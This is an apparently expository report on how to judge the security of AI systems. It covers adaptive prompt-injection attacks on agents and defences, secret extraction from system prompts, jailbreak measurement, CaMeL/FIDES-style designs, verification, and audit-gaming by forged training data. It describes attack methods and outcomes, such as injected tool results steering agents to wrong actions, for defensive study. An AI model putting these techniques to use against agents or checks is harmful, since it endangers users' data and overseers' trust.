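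The table shows results for the seven defences that can be added to an existing model, tested with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 80 AgentDojo scenarios (slightly fewer for Protect AI). The program could query the assistant up to 800 times per scenario, and a scenario counted as a success if any query worked. The median number of queries covers only the scenarios in which the program succeeded.

| Defence | How it works | Standard attack | Adaptive search | Median queries needed |
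|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI | Separate detector model | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | Separate detector model | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | Separate detector model | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | Separate detector model | 0% | 71% | 46 |
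| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions | 0% | 89% | 20 |

The standard attack had a success rate of 0 per cent against another model, GPT-5 Mini, without any added defence, so it could not have shown whether a defence helped. The search program succeeded in 75 per cent of the scenarios. The 2026 paper *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* also reports higher success rates under adaptive attacks on two models, for every type of defence it tested.

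Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 people and $20,000 in prizes. They compared people with the search program on 29 scenarios that both attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69 per cent. The comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the program had only one run. The best competitor who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75 per cent.

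In the same competition, only 0.2 per cent of the individual messages that people submitted against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching worked. People still beat the defence, and the rate was also 0.2 per cent without it. A developer could nevertheless quote that number as evidence that the defence is strong.

### A perfect score against three attackers

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much the result depends on the attacker. They built 100 artificial scenarios in which an assistant uses software tools to do something for a user, such as booking a tutoring session. The attacker can add text to the last tool result that the assistant reads. To succeed, the attacker must get the assistant to immediately use an unrelated tool with almost exactly the right details, for example to record a particular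 blood pressure.

The attacker is a group of language model agents working together. The agents form eight teams of two, and each team starts with a different strategy. Each agent may test up to 20 messages on the assistant, for a total of up to 320 per scenario. The agents can see the best messages found so far, leave notes for their own team and read summaries of the other teams' notes.

Kurakin and colleagues kept this arrangement fixed and changed the model that ran the agents. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each assistant resisted every attack. The first four result columns cover only the first 150 queries.

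| Assistant's model | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks | Gemini 4 Argon attacks | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 66 |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted every scenario against three attackers, though the paper elsewhere gives 99.1 per cent for one of these results. Against the strongest attacker, another copy of Gemini 4 Argon, it resisted 87 per cent of the scenarios at 150 queries and 66 per cent at the full budget, so more than half of the successful attacks came after the 150th query.

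After 100 scenarios without a success, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 per cent on the share of similar scenarios in which the same attacker would succeed. Even if that bound is correct, it doesn't apply to the fourth attacker, which succeeded in 13 per cent. Testing more scenarios with the weaker attackers would have tightened the bound but not extended it to the fourth. A report of a perfect score should therefore name the attacker and state the number of queries and what the attacker could see. Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate against Gemini 4 Argon rose from zero to 8 per cent of scenarios when it could read the assistant's private reasoning.

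Even the 66 per cent may be too favourable, because the attackers in the main results couldn't record new strategies as they moved from one scenario to the next. In a side experiment on Gemini 3.8 Flash, Kurakin and colleagues let the strongest attacker do this. The assistant then resisted only 5 per cent of the scenarios at 150 queries, compared with about 35 per cent when the attacker couldn't record new strategies.

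Other features of the experiment make the assistants look worse than they might be in practice. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences outside the model, such as filters that screen for injected instructions. They also chose harmless goals, so that a model couldn't pass merely by recognising that an action was dangerous. The experiment therefore measures how often a model follows injected instructions, and a real product might follow them less often when the action is harmful, such as sending somebody's invoices to an attacker. In a smaller test with outside defences on and malicious goals, an attacker with 25 queries per scenario succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios. The two tests differed in too many other ways to tell how much the defences contributed.

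An adaptive attack, meaning one written for a particular defence, can still be weak. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a defence in which ordinary software checks every action against a set of rules. A standard attack succeeded in 25.8 per cent of cases without Progent and 4.2 per cent with it. They then wrote an attack for Progent, which succeeded in only 2.6 per cent of cases. They suspect that disguising the attack's instruction as routine made the assistant less likely to follow it, and they acknowledge that the low rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a good defence. In one of the three simulated workplaces, no attack worked even without Progent, so that workplace gave no evidence of whether Progent helped.

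### Fifteen thousand attacks on an output filter

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, found a defence that an adaptive attacker did not break. Most of the researchers work for a company that sells security testing for AI systems. They put three secrets, such as an access token, in Gemini 2.5 Pro's standing instructions. A second copy of the model tried to extract the secrets, making ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds and using the results of each round to write the next round's attacks.

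Several of the defences were instructions that the model itself had to follow, and all of these eventually failed when used alone. Rules against revealing secrets failed in round 49, and special marks around the user's text failed in round 84. Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's lasted until round 247, and repeating the security rules at the end of the prompt lasted until round 277. Screening the user's messages before they reached the model failed in round 39. After only 25 rounds, most of these defences had leaked nothing worse than fragments.

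The output filter was ordinary software that blocked any reply containing text from the secret instructions. Deep and colleagues ran three campaigns of 500 rounds against the filter alone and three against all the defences combined. They report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although six campaigns of 5,000 attacks each would total 30,000.

The rule of three doesn't apply here, because an adaptive attacker tries to make each attempt better than the last. 15,000 failed attacks therefore don't justify the upper bound of 0.02 per cent that the rule would put on the success rate. One attack in these campaigns scored 0.10 out of 1 for extracting part of the instructions, and a rewritten version scored 0.95. In a separate experiment, Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker who saw each result before writing the next message succeeded more often than one who sent the same number of independent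 messages.

A tester who had stopped just before the last of these defences failed would have seen 2,760 attacks without a serious leak. Using the rule of three, the tester would have estimated the chance of a serious leak in the next ten attacks at no more than about 1 per cent, but those attacks did produce one. The tester would have had no grounds for assuming that the chance was constant. The leak doesn't prove that the chance had risen, however, since a small constant chance can also produce a leak after a long quiet period.

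If each campaign counts as one trial, six clean campaigns rule out only campaign success rates above 39 per cent. This calculation also treats the two versions of the defence as one.

A better reason to trust the filter is that it compares each reply with a known text, and persuading the model cannot change the result. If the code is correct, no reply can contain a secret in its original form. Deep and colleagues also used exact text matching to detect leaks, so a working filter would block any reply they could count as a leak, and the trial mostly confirmed that the filter's code worked.

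The filter could not detect a secret in another form. If the model had spelled out the token with spaces between the letters, or put it into a simple code, the reply could have passed the filter and counted as no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and they did not test attacks that build up to a request over several messages. The rule was also unusually easy to write because the developer knew the three secrets in advance. A filter like this could protect a password in the email assistant's instructions, but it would do much less to protect other people's mail, which the assistant could leak by summarising it. Designs that block injection by construction do not need to recognise leaks.

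### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

One example is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, with success rates of 89 and 31 per cent. For the first method, the researchers sampled 392 answers to each harmful request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. For the second, they sampled only one. If a request gets a harmful answer 1 per cent of the time, at least one of 392 answers will be harmful with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98 per cent. So the comparison doesn't show that the first method is better.

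Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to an older model from Meta and sampled 50 answers to each at a setting that makes answers more random. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. Another study had reported 88 per cent for its best jailbreak on this model, with a similar number of attempts but a different judge. Much of a jailbreak's apparent success may therefore come from repeated attempts.

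A judge's mistakes can also distort comparisons between systems. If a is the true success rate, h is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes, and f is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes, the measured rate is on average h × a + f × (1 − a). For example, if attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, a judge with h = 0.9 and f = 0.3 on the first and h = 0.76 and f = 0.16 on the second is right 80 per cent of the time on both. Yet the measured rates are 60 per cent and 46 per cent, so the second system looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

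The error is worse when real successes are rare. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, estimate that simple judges, which look for telltale phrases, have an h of about 0.9 and an f of about 0.3. With a true success rate of 5 per cent, the measured rate would be 33 per cent, and six out of seven reported successes would be false. They also describe an error that makes systems look safer than they are. Some testing tools record an attack as a failure when the judge can't score the answer, for instance because it was cut off, but answers often get cut off or blocked when an attack is starting to work. Noumi and colleagues recommend reporting unscoreable answers separately.

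A high attack success rate is weak evidence about a system's safety when few of the requests are clearly forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that a study had used as examples of forbidden political activity. They judged that answering would clearly break the company's policy for only one, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

*AgentSecBench* (2026) tests each defence against exactly the same attack, on the grounds that a comparison means nothing if one defence faced a stronger attack. This makes the results comparable but leaves out attackers who adapt. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) instead gives competing attack methods the same number of queries. For adaptive trials, it makes more sense to give every attacker the same model, access and budget, and let their messages differ. If the messages are fixed, the trial will favour whichever defence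 they happen to work badly against.

### How much the attacker can spend

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, rather than how difficult it was to break. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day. This is their reply to developers who might object that every defence fails against unlimited effort, so such a trial makes useful defences look as bad as useless ones. Good encryption also depends on attackers having limited computing power, but breaking it takes far more than anyone has.

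That standard is right for a claim of general robustness, but it is stricter than many firms need. The threat model should state how many queries the attacker can make and what they cost, and testers should report the success rate at several budgets. In the table of seven defences, Spotlighting raised the median number of queries only from 13 to 14, which would hardly slow an attacker. PIGuard raised it to 46 and resisted attack in 29 per cent of the scenarios, which might be enough to stop a casual attacker. But it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed from 74 to 39 per cent.

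An attack's success rate with one number of attempts is a poor guide to its rate with another. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for its model Claude Opus 4.5, in which injection attacks on a coding assistant succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7 per cent chance of success, the rates would have been 38 per cent with ten attempts and 99 per cent with a hundred. The actual rates grew more slowly, probably because some scenarios were much harder than others. In other systems they might grow faster, if the attacker learns quickly.

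The results for Gemini 4 Argon can be used to estimate what each successful attack would cost. Suppose, for illustration, that each query costs the attacker £1 and that the attacker uses the whole query budget on every scenario where the attack fails. With a limit of 150 queries, each success would cost roughly £1,000 to £1,150, depending on how early the successes came. With a limit of 320, the cost would fall to roughly £710 to £880, so the more persistent attacker would pay less per success. At either limit, the attack would be worthwhile for a thief who expected to make £50,000 from stolen invoices, but not for one who expected £100.

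A limit on messages to the real system doesn't limit how much an attacker can practise elsewhere. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description and a simulation of an AI system that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After trying many messages in the simulation, GPT-Red attacked the real system and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. If the email assistant is a product that anyone can buy, a thief can practise on a private copy and send the firm only the message that worked. The threat model therefore needs one limit for practice and another for attempts on the firm's own system.

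## Mathematical guarantees and the assumptions under them

A proof covers every input in a stated set, whereas an attack trial covers only the inputs that its attackers tried. Even a cleverer attacker with a larger budget can't violate what was proved without using an input outside that set or making one of the assumptions false. The redesign that kept other people's mail away from the email assistant relied on a small, informal proof of this kind.

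Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, writes that a proof guarantees certain properties within a model of the system, provided that its assumptions hold. An attacker can therefore look for a harm that the properties don't cover, a detail that the model leaves out, or an assumption that is false in practice. Herley's point that nobody can observe a real system to be secure still applies, because the proof is about a model.

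### Certified robustness for image classifiers

A classifier is certifiably robust at a given picture if someone can prove that its answer stays the same for every picture within a certain distance. Exact proofs of this kind are hard to obtain for large neural networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, got round the difficulty by proving something about a new classifier built from the network. Others had proposed the construction shortly before, with weaker guarantees. It works as follows:

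1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every colour value in each copy, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the ordinary classifier on each noisy copy.
3. Return the label that comes up most often.

Let p₁ be the probability that the ordinary classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for any change to the picture smaller than

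R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 because 99 per cent of the area under the curve lies to the left of that point. If σ is 0.5 and p₁ is 0.99, then p₂ is at most 0.01, and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. The radius is then 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The proof works because changing the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. After a small shift, the new cloud still mostly overlaps the old one, which limits how much the proportions of the labels can change. Cohen and colleagues calculated the worst case over all classifiers with the same p₁. In the example, the top label's probability falls from 0.99 to no less than 0.91 after a shift of 0.5, and to no less than 0.63 after a shift of 1. It cannot fall to one half, where another label could overtake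 it, until the shift reaches 1.16. They also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

The theorem holds for any ordinary classifier, so it also rules out any backdoor whose trigger changes a certified picture by less than R.

Nobody can calculate p₁ exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the top label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability, accepting a 0.1 per cent chance that the certificate was wrong. As with the rule of three, even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, p₁ might be slightly below 1, which limits the certified radius to about 3.8 times σ. But the tester generates the noise, so the samples are certain to come from the distribution in the theorem, which is an advantage over testing with a list of prompts.

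The radius is a distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A radius of 1 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to change 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255. A change of 1.16 spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels alters each value by less than one step. A sticker that changes 1,000 pixels by 100 steps is at a distance of about 12, far outside the guarantee, and rotating the picture usually falls outside it too. The certificate shows only that the label is stable, so the label may still be wrong.

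Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels:

| Radius | Noise σ | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct and certified at this radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

More noise allows larger radii but obscures more of the image. These results are from 2019 and do not show the best accuracy available in 2026. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that achieved larger radii by adding adversarial training, as well as attempts to certify regions of other shapes. Better training can raise the percentages, but a certificate from this kind of noise still covers only changes within the radius.

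Such a certificate would be of little use for the email assistant. A thief's injection message doesn't need to resemble a legitimate one, so a guarantee about slightly altered messages would not cover most of what the thief might send.

### Agents whose actions untrusted text cannot choose

Designers of agents can instead limit what a successful prompt injection can affect. In the redesigned email assistant, they did this by removing the mailbox search. Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES are designs that let an agent keep such tools.

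*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL divides the work between two language models. A privileged model sees the user's request but no outside text, and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools, and can only supply values that the plan requires. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan.

Suppose an employee asks the email assistant to find Bob's address in recent messages and tell him that the meeting is at three. The plan is to fetch the messages, have the quarantined model extract an address, and send the meeting time to that address. One of the messages contains an instruction for the assistant to forward ten invoices. Even if the quarantined model follows that instruction, it can only return an address, and the plan has no step that forwards invoices.

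The thief could still make the quarantined model return the thief's address instead of Bob's. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, therefore distinguish control flow integrity from data flow security. Control flow integrity means that only the planner decides which actions can run and in what order. Data flow security concerns the values that go into those actions. Separating the two models guarantees only control flow integrity. For data flow security, CaMeL tags every value with its source and with who may read it, and the interpreter checks a policy before each action. A policy might forbid sending mail to an address that came from a stranger's message. That policy would also block the employee's honest request if Bob's address came from such a message.

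In FIDES, the planning model chooses one action at a time, so it can react to what it finds. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data a label that records whether it is trusted and who may read it. Data made from several sources gets the strictest combination of their labels. If Ann, Bill and Cath may read one document, and Bill, Cath and Dan may read another, then only Bill and Cath may read a summary of both. Ordinary software enforces two main rules:

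- The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision depended on trusted data alone.
- The agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

FIDES stores untrusted text in named variables, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading them. If the plan depends on what the text says, the planner can have a quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether a message asks for a meeting. A stranger who controls the message then controls only one bit of the planner's input. The planner may also read the whole message, but the planner's context then counts as untrusted, and the first rule blocks any consequential action that follows.

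Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy, which means that for any fixed sequence of actions, changing the secret data doesn't change the data an attacker can observe. The property doesn't cover what an attacker learns from the agent's choice of actions. If the email assistant writes to a supplier only when the mailbox contains a complaint about that supplier, the supplier can infer the complaint from receiving a message. The proof also doesn't cover leaks through timing. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger property that would cover leaks through the choice of actions, but it would practically forbid the agent from doing anything publicly visible after reading a secret.

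The guarantee also needs correct labels and policies. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists the user, the planning model and the tools' code among the things that FIDES and similar designs trust. An employee who pastes a stranger's text into a request breaks the assumption about the user, because the software will label the text as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted, so one forgotten label can cause it to trust data it shouldn't.

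In tests with the standard AgentDojo attacks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none with them on. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes with the policies on, but Costa and colleagues inspected such cases by hand and excluded them, for instance because the policy allowed the action or because the attack only changed some text. The zero count therefore means that no attack broke the policies. A stranger's email could still make the quarantined model produce an empty summary, which the agent would pass on.

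Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have mostly tested these designs with fixed attacks. That limitation matters less for actions that the policies rule out whatever the model does than for mistakes in the labels, policies and code, which an adaptive attacker would look for.

The rules also block some honest work. Costa and colleagues measured the percentage of tasks that agents completed when nobody was attacking them, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

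| Kind of task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the first rule forbids. A better model cannot remove that conflict, but some other failures came from GPT-4o misusing the variables. With a stronger model, o1, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41. CaMeL reduced task completion by less in its own test, completing 77 per cent of tasks under attack compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, according to Narisetty and colleagues. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

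Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to the secure designs, because the undefended agent is tested without supervision, whereas real products often ask a person to approve consequential actions. FIDES needs to ask only when an action would break a policy. They built a version of FIDES that plans around the policies and can ask the user to endorse a piece of text. If a trustworthy email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This version needed up to 1.9 times fewer human decisions than FIDES. Fewer requests also help security, because people who see too many tend to approve them without thinking. But the system treats endorsed text as trusted, so the guarantee no longer protects a user who endorses a message containing an injection.

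The approach is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A policy can restrict a tool called "send email", but the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues had a planner write a complete plan with many branches before seeing the screen, and kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. An attacker could no longer add actions to the plan, but could still influence which branch the agent took. For example, if the plan told the agent to close any cookie notice, an advertisement made to look like one could lead it to a malicious website. Foerster and colleagues tested ways to detect such deception, but these defences are probabilistic and offer no guarantee.

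### Verified software around the model

CaMeL and FIDES rely on ordinary software instead of the model for security, and that software may have bugs of its own. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, is easier for some programs than for others. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's interpreter inherits features of Python that make strong guarantees about information flow difficult.

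Verifying a single plan is easier than verifying the whole interpreter. Nikolaou and colleagues translate each of CaMeL's plans into a finite diagram of possible steps, and a program called a model checker examines every path through it before the agent acts. For example, the checker can establish that no path disconnects a computer from the network before someone has approved the disconnection. The diagram deliberately includes some paths that could never occur, so the checker may reject a safe plan.

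The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system. It has 8,700 lines of code and a proof of about 200,000 lines. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the work at 20 person-years. The proved properties include confidentiality, meaning one program cannot read another's secrets without permission.

Four years after the confidentiality proof, researchers showed that an attack called Spectre could still reveal secrets. Modern processors predict which way a program will branch and start on the work early. If the branch depends on a secret, the running time varies slightly, and an attacker who measures the time can work out the secret. The attack didn't require a mistake in the proof, because the proven property didn't cover running time. According to Böhme, people recognised only in hindsight that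 running time must not depend on secrets. This requirement is also hard to state in full, because processors have many optimisations that can affect timing.

Language models have since made proofs much easier to write. A model may produce nonsense, but *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that this does no harm because a small program called a proof checker rejects every invalid proof, and the model has to try again. People therefore don't need to read the proof, but they still need to read the statement it proves, because the proof checker doesn't check whether that statement describes the right property.

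In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to prove properties of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually fuzzes widely used software. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

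The proofs concern 239 entry points, the small test programs through which a fuzzer feeds inputs to a library. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, they show that each compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. A fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of those inputs. Because the proofs are about the compiled programs rather than the source code, a compiler fault cannot invalidate them.

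The proofs are still narrow in scope. They assume mathematical models of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, so they don't cover the different compiled program that a firm runs if its servers use another kind of processor. They also don't cover parts of a library that the test programs never call, or show that the library gives the right answer. The Android image editor that left cropped parts of pictures in the file could have satisfied the same property, because it could reveal them without crashing. For the email assistant, a verified attachment reader would stop a thief from taking over the server with a malformed file, but it would still pass the language model a well-formed file that contains a prompt injection.

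### Certificates that a model passed a check

A company can use two cryptographic tools to prove that its model meets a standard without revealing the model. The first is a commitment, which hides the model from the auditor but prevents the company from changing it later. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the auditor that the committed model has a stated property and reveals nothing else. The commitment also lets customers check later that the company is still using the model that passed.

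*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how a company can cheat without breaking any of the cryptography. In its hypothetical example, an insurer saves money by denying claims. An auditor requires 95 per cent accuracy on a set of past claims, but the insurer sees this set before it commits to a model. The proof then establishes only that the model is accurate on those claims.

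The insurer forges training data that includes every audit claim with the correct decision. It then adds near-copies of each claim, with one number nudged slightly up or down, and labels them all "deny". With 1,000 audit claims and 20 numbers in each, this makes 40,000 near-copies. The insurer uses the standard method to train a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, on this data. The resulting tree passes the audit perfectly. Luck and colleagues prove that it approves a claim only if the claim is almost identical to one of the audit claims, so it denies nearly everyone else.

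The insurer did train its model correctly, so a further proof of that would not help. Standard statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit data don't reliably help either, because the insurer can add more copies of the audit claims until the two sets look alike. In one experiment, a model had over 99 per cent accuracy on the audited data and less than 30 per cent on new data from the same source. Most of the experiments used decision trees, but preliminary ones suggest that the attack also works on neural networks.

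The same method defeats fairness checks. Luck and colleagues trained models that treated men and women almost equally on the audit data and almost as unequally as possible on other data. They also attacked a certificate for differential privacy, a method that adds noise during training to hide the influence of any one person's record. If a company includes someone's record many times, the record has more influence and the standard amount of noise no longer hides it. This attack doesn't require the company to know the audit data.

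Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three were vulnerable as described. The other three were described in too little detail to be sure, but their designers suggested using public datasets, which a dishonest company could study in advance. Even the three schemes that resisted the attack certify only the data or queries they check.

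In the proposed repair, the company commits to its model before the auditor draws fresh data at random, then proves how the model performs on those data. The company can no longer fit the model to the audit data, so ordinary statistics apply. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5 per cent, draws 10,000 cases, and passes any model with at most 7 per cent errors on them. A model whose true error rate is above 9 per cent then has less than a one in 1,000 chance of passing. With 40,000 cases, the auditor could lower the 7 per cent limit to 6 per cent and have the same confidence of rejecting any model whose true error rate is above 7 per cent.

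The auditor needs a new sample for each audit, because a company that knows the old sample could train on it. The repair also doesn't extend easily to the differential privacy certificate, where the company supplies the training data. Luck and colleagues suggest having each person sign their own record, which would expose duplicates, but leave an efficient design to future work.

The repaired certificate still measures average performance on randomly drawn cases, so a model with a signature backdoor would almost certainly pass.

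## What a record without known exploitation shows

The firm first told its customer that it knew of no exploitation in two years. The value of this answer as evidence depends on how likely it is that the firm would have learned of an exploitation.

### From an attempt to a report

The customer can learn that somebody exploited a flaw only if someone tries to exploit it, the attempt succeeds, somebody detects it, and whoever detects it reports it. The record stays clean if nobody notices a theft, or if the firm discovers one and tells nobody.

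Suppose the email assistant is vulnerable. For illustration, let the chance that someone attacks it within two years be 0.2, that the attack succeeds 0.9, that the firm notices 0.3, and that the firm then reports it 0.5. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the chance that the customer hears of an exploitation is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 2.7 per cent. The customer of a vulnerable assistant would therefore have a record without known exploitation 97.3 per cent of the time.

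Ignoring false reports, a secure assistant always has a clean record. If the customer initially thought the assistant was equally likely to be vulnerable or secure, a clean record lowers the probability that it is vulnerable from 50 per cent to 0.973/(0.973 + 1), or 49.3 per cent.

The record is hardly better evidence that nobody has already exploited the assistant. Before hearing about the record, the customer should put the chance of a successful attack at 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9, or 9 per cent. Hearing about it lowers that chance only to 7.8 per cent.

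The probability of a vulnerability falls slowly as the record without known exploitation grows longer. Ten clean years would bring it down to 47 per cent if every two-year period gave an independent chance of discovery. The periods are seldom independent, though. For example, a firm that misses a theft in the first year because it keeps no log of what its assistant sends will miss one in the tenth year for the same reason.

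### Better logs and more attackers

The same two years without known exploitation can be much stronger evidence of security at another firm. The table varies the assumed chances but keeps the customer's starting opinion at 50 per cent.

| Situation | Tries | Succeeds | Detected | Reported | Chance that a vulnerable system has a known exploitation | Probability of a vulnerability after a clean record |
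|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.7% | 49% |
| Good logs and prompt reporting | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 15% | 46% |
| Many motivated attackers | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 13% | 47% |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 73% | 21% |

Neither a higher chance of attack nor a higher chance of detection achieves much alone, because the two chances multiply and a low value for either keeps the product low. Excellent logs provide little evidence of security if nobody wants to attack the system. A year without known exploitation can justify real confidence in a payment system that criminals attack every day and whose owner reconciles every transaction.

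Logs can also show whether anyone has tried to attack a system. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) object that researchers usually begin an attack at the moment of exploitation and skip reconnaissance, the probing through which an attacker learns how a model responds. They found that this probing differs so much from ordinary use that simple detectors can stop some existing attacks before they start, though they don't expect this to hold for every application. Where it does hold, a log full of failed attacks shows that people have tried, so auditors don't have to guess. Logs show far less about an attacker who can practise on a private copy of the model.

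The firm can also measure its chance of detecting a leak. If a colleague makes a leaky copy of the assistant send out some invoices and nobody raises an alarm, that chance is low, and the two years without a known leak are weak evidence that the assistant is secure.

### How long flaws last unnoticed

The figures above are assumptions, but researchers have measured how long some real flaws in ordinary software escaped notice. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) traces the history of OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long given priority to security. The study begins with a version released in 1998, by which time the developers had audited the code extensively and repaired numerous vulnerabilities. Over the next seven and a half years, people reported 140 more, 87 of which were already in the 1998 version.

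Half of those 87 flaws went undiscovered for more than 2.6 years. The true median lifetime is probably longer, because the calculation excludes flaws that nobody had found by 2005 and counts from 1998 even for older code.

Reports of the original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A statistical model that fitted the data estimated that people had found 67.6 per cent of these flaws, which would leave about 42 undiscovered. But the number of reports also depends on how hard people look, so the decline could mean that fewer flaws remained or that fewer people were searching. Ozment and Schechter point out that vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched, for how long, or with what skill.

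Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, had earlier been unable to rule out that people find flaws in a piece of software at a constant rate for long periods. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and agreed with Ozment and Schechter, although they found that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code. Spring goes further than Rescorla and argues that undiscovered vulnerabilities are effectively unlimited. The argument rests on a theorem that no general procedure can decide what an arbitrary program will do. The theorem rules out a method that lists every flaw in every program, but it doesn't show that any particular program has endless flaws, so OpenBSD could still have improved.

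Cryptonewz's *Anthropic's Mythos AI could have major implications for DeFi* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found long-hidden flaws in OpenBSD, the video software FFmpeg and core parts of Linux. All three are open source, so anyone could have read the code at any time.

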